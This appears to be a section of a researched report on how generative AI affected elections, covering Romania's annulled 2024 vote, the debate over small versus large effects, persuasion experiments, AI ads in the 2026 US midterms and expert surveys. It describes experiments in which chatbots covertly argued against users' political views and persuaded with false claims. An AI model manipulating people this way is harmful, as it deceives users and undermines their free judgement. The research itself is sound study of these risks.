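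### Romania's annulled vote

On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, two days before the run-off. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had trailed far behind the leaders in most polls, had come first on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending, and his support had grown largely on TikTok.

The case often appears in discussions of AI and elections, and the court's ruling did refer to the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign, along with undeclared funding. But the ruling did not identify a deepfake or any other generated content that had misled voters. The intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified two days before the ruling dealt mainly with distribution. They described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became highly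 active shortly before the vote, payments to influencers, and a failure to label Georgescu's videos as political advertising.

Much of that operation needed no generative AI. Georgescu appeared in his own videos, the influencers were real people, and the accounts got TikTok's recommendation system, a form of AI that selects content but does not create it, to show his material to more users. Operators may have used a chatbot to write comments, which would be hard to detect. The Oman Observer quoted Madalina Botan, a political communication scholar in Bucharest, on malevolent uses of AI, and she also stressed how quickly the operation had made content go viral. Public evidence does not show that generative AI materially affected the result or its annulment.

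The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December, citing "serious indications" of foreign interference. The proceedings concerned TikTok's recommendation system and its handling of political advertising. Romania's authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election, which Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won in May 2025. A database based on the court's wording could list the annulment as the most serious AI incident of 2024, even though the only evidence would be the term "artificial intelligence" in the ruling.

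## The dispute over effects, and expert opinion since 2024

Researchers who looked back at the 2024 elections disagree about how much generative AI mattered. Inga Trauthig, who led the IPIE's count of 215 incidents, judged that harmful misuse had largely outweighed the potential benefits, although the IPIE conceded that the effect on any particular election is hard to measure. Two months later, in the Knight Institute paper *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argued that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen, and that older sources of influence had mattered more than AI.

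Both judgements can be right, because AI could have done more harm than good and still changed very few votes. Trauthig compared harmful uses of AI with helpful ones, while Simon and Altay compared AI with everything else that shapes an election, including politicians' willingness to lie.

Sacha Altay worked on both sides of this comparison. He was the lead author of the IPIE's 2024 survey report and is the first-named editor of the full report on its 2025 survey. A survey report records the respondents' views, which its authors may not share. The respondents were also answering a different question. Someone can think that AI spam and harassment have made the world's information environment worse and also that AI decided no election in 2024.

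### The case for small effects

Simon and Altay rely heavily on research about older forms of persuasion. They cite a 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which estimated an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In a later experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only very small effects on turnout. If professional campaigns with large budgets barely influence voters, deepfakes probably won't influence them much more.

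However, an average effect near zero doesn't rule out a large effect from an exceptional message. Most campaign ads tell voters little that is new about candidates they already know, whereas a believable recording of a candidate taking a bribe would give them new information. Much of this evidence is also American, and Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic systems, so it may not hold for every country in the IPIE's count.

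The argument about audiences in *Don't Panic (Yet)* starts from the fear that AI will flood voters with false material. This would matter only if AI helped people who spread falsehoods more than it helped reliable sources, and if voters saw the material and were persuaded by it. The paper accepts the first condition for the sake of argument and treats the second as the main obstacle, because voters have limited attention and most get their political news from a few sources they trust. The people who read the most misinformation tend to look for it, and the internet already gives them plenty. More realistic fakes would also make little difference, since a poor-quality video shared by the BBC has more influence than a polished one from a stranger.

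This argument is weaker where voters have few reliable sources. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more impact in such places, though they see no reason why it would do better than other false content. The argument is also weaker if a forger can get into a trusted outlet. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. According to Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, legitimate outlets published some of this work. Their readers would have had no obvious reason to suspect it.

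Another common fear is *microtargeting*, the use of personal data to send different messages to different voters. AI makes it cheap to write a separate message for each person. But in experiments that Simon and Altay cite, messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader were not statistically more persuasive than its generic ones. Campaigns also need accurate data about each voter and still have to pay to reach them. Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, found in a report on the 2024 campaign that most American campaign teams used AI for routine tasks such as drafting emails and social media posts. That explains why microtargeting with AI had little effect in 2024, but campaigns could learn to use the tools better.

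Many voters also acquire a party preference early in life and interpret political news in light of it. Social class, group identity, friends and local mobilisation all affect whether and how people vote. These causes account for most votes, but the small number they don't explain can decide a close election. Simon and Altay therefore have a strong case that AI did not reshape electorates in 2024, but a weaker one that it never affected a close result.

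Finally, Simon and Altay argue that attention to AI distracts from more serious threats, including measures that stop people from voting, intimidation of election officials, and attacks on journalists and politicians. They see the alarm as the latest in a series of panics about new technology. Attention is limited, but people can also use AI to carry out these older threats. The fake Biden call was an attempt to keep people from voting, and someone can use a deepfake to intimidate an official or a journalist.

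### Harms that vote counts miss

International IDEA found that AI amplified abuse of female and LGBTQIA+ candidates in Brazil and Mexico. This doesn't contradict Simon and Altay's conclusion about election results, because a study of votes would miss some of the harm. A sexual deepfake can humiliate a candidate even if every viewer knows it is fake, and it may lead her to withdraw or discourage other women from standing.

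False claims that real material is AI-made are also hard to measure. According to one viral argument, a genuine photograph of Kamala Harris's crowd was fake because the side of her plane didn't reflect the people. Thousands of people had been there, and the Atlantic Council explained that the plane was angled away from them. The accusation could spread simply because people had heard for months how good AI fakes were.

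Research that Simon and Altay cite to support their own case makes this danger look more serious. An analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are good at spotting false news but tend to be too sceptical of true news. That makes them harder to fool with a deepfake, but it also makes it easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording. Warnings about deepfakes could add to this scepticism, so even accurate warnings may do some harm.

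Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* listed last-minute attempts to deter voters and the dismissal of authentic material among the dangers. It also noted that AI had so far changed the information landscape less than people had expected. But the article describes the situation about a year after ChatGPT's launch, before most of the 2024 votes, so this observation can't show what happened in them.

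### Persuasion experiments since 2024

Later experiments have shown that chatbots can change political opinions, at least when people agree to talk to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, then exchanged text messages with an AI model or a person who argued for it, without knowing which. They typically talked for 14 minutes, then rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

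| Persuader | Shift compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. This undermines the more hopeful suggestion in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that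 chatbots may persuade better when the evidence is on their side.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised donations more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. The AI's effect on donations was also undetectable about four and a half months later.

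These participants had accepted payment to take part in a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a less artificial situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

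The covert chatbot shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. A chatbot can't force its users into an open political argument, so the researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. The covert result partly depends on how often users raised the topic. A chatbot that brought up politics itself might have more effect, but users would also be more likely to notice.

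Reach matters as much as persuasiveness. A rough estimate of the effect on a whole electorate is:

share of voters reached × average shift among those reached

If one voter in 20 had an openly persuasive conversation, and all the conversations pushed in the same direction, the average shift would be about one point (0.05 × 21). If half of all voters used a chatbot that argued covertly, the average shift would be half a point (0.5 × 1). The shares of voters are invented, and a change of opinion on one policy may not change a vote. But the calculations show that a one-point effect could matter in a close race if a company with a very large audience produced it, while a single campaign would struggle to reach enough people.

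Campaigns have some reason to try persuading voters with AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Felix Simon, Altay's co-author, now accepts that AI can persuade. His article *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an AI model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. He still expects the difficulty of getting people's attention to limit the effect.

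None of these experiments can establish how AI affected the 2024 elections. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and both their study and the eight-week experiment measured opinions about policy, not votes. The best-known cases of 2024 were recordings, images and automated calls, which recipients could not question or argue with. Few people then used chatbots for political news. In one survey of six countries that year, 5% had used generative AI to get the latest news. A 21-point shift in opinion after a conversation is therefore not evidence that the fake Biden call worked, and the weak effect of covert persuasion doesn't show that it failed, since the call was meant to lower turnout.

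Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had such a powerful tool, its results should be visible, and finds no evidence of them. This is some evidence against large effects but weaker evidence against small ones, because campaigns often keep their methods private and a shift of a point or two is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the polls.

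### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

AI advertising became much more common in the United States after 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI ads by May 2026. Its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the count had reached 220 by mid-October. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the spending at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, with 90% of the ads from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

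That ratio implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 promoting such ads in the 2024 cycle. Closer monitoring may explain part of the increase, but the increase is so large that monitoring probably doesn't explain most of it. The dollar figures cover what campaigns paid to show the ads, some of which used AI only in part, and exclude what campaigns paid for AI.

The totals are probably too low. The Wesleyan researchers looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for AI visuals in the ads they tracked. But Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer or disclosure, and that no federal rules governed the use of AI in politics. Chatbots may not help viewers identify these ads. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested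 chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material.

CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that some campaigns also began to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, sometimes to persuade them. The persuasion experiments are more relevant to this practice than to the deepfakes of 2024, but many people ignore campaign texts and so are unaffected by them. The spending and the new tools show that AI became more prevalent between the two elections, but not how much it affected votes.

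### Expert opinion in 2025 and 2026

Researchers became more pessimistic after 2024, but they continued to worry more about platforms than about AI. The IPIE ran its 2025 survey in 76 countries from 12 June to 7 July. Of the 438 respondents, 72% expected the information environment to worsen, and 75% considered the lack of platform accountability a big or extreme threat. They rated the effects of search engines more favourably than those of social media, recommendation systems or AI, and saw the dominance of large private media companies as the main barrier to a diversity of voices.

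The 17% response rate leaves a lot of room for error. If it is the share of invited researchers who replied, the IPIE invited about 2,600 people, and about 12% of them answered "worsen". The share of pessimists among everyone invited could in principle be anything from 12%, if none of those who didn't reply were pessimistic, to 95%, if all of them were, though neither extreme is plausible.

Career and funding pressures, which have little to do with deepfakes, may also have affected the respondents' outlook. Thirty-four percent censored themselves on social media because they worried about their careers, and lack of funding had overtaken access to data as the main barrier to research.

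The IPIE presented a fourth survey, of 470 experts from 71 countries, in September 2026. According to its announcement in the Social Science Research Council's *IPIE Global Expert Survey 2026*, three in four expected the information environment to worsen over the next year, the highest share so far. The rise from 72% is only about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Unaccountable platforms were again the biggest concern, ahead of generative AI, but concern about AI was growing, especially about AI-generated video.

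*Disinformation in practice* (Altay and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a survey of 106 French practitioners who deal with disinformation in the armed forces, government, regulators, civil society and the media. They mostly blamed platforms and the systems that amplify content, and put less weight on public demand. Altay and Simon had taken nearly the opposite position in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, calling the role of demand perhaps the most important lesson of misinformation research. This is the second time Altay has published survey answers that differ from his own argument.

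Surveys specifically about AI give it more prominence. The two smaller surveys from 2026, of 54 and 21 specialists, focused on AI disinformation and produced disagreements about remedies and rankings of different kinds of fake. In an earlier survey of AI researchers that Simon and Altay cite, 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Respondents can rank AI below platform owners only if the questionnaire lists both, as the IPIE's does. Platforms also decide how widely AI fakes spread, so some respondents who named platforms as the main threat may have been thinking partly of AI content.
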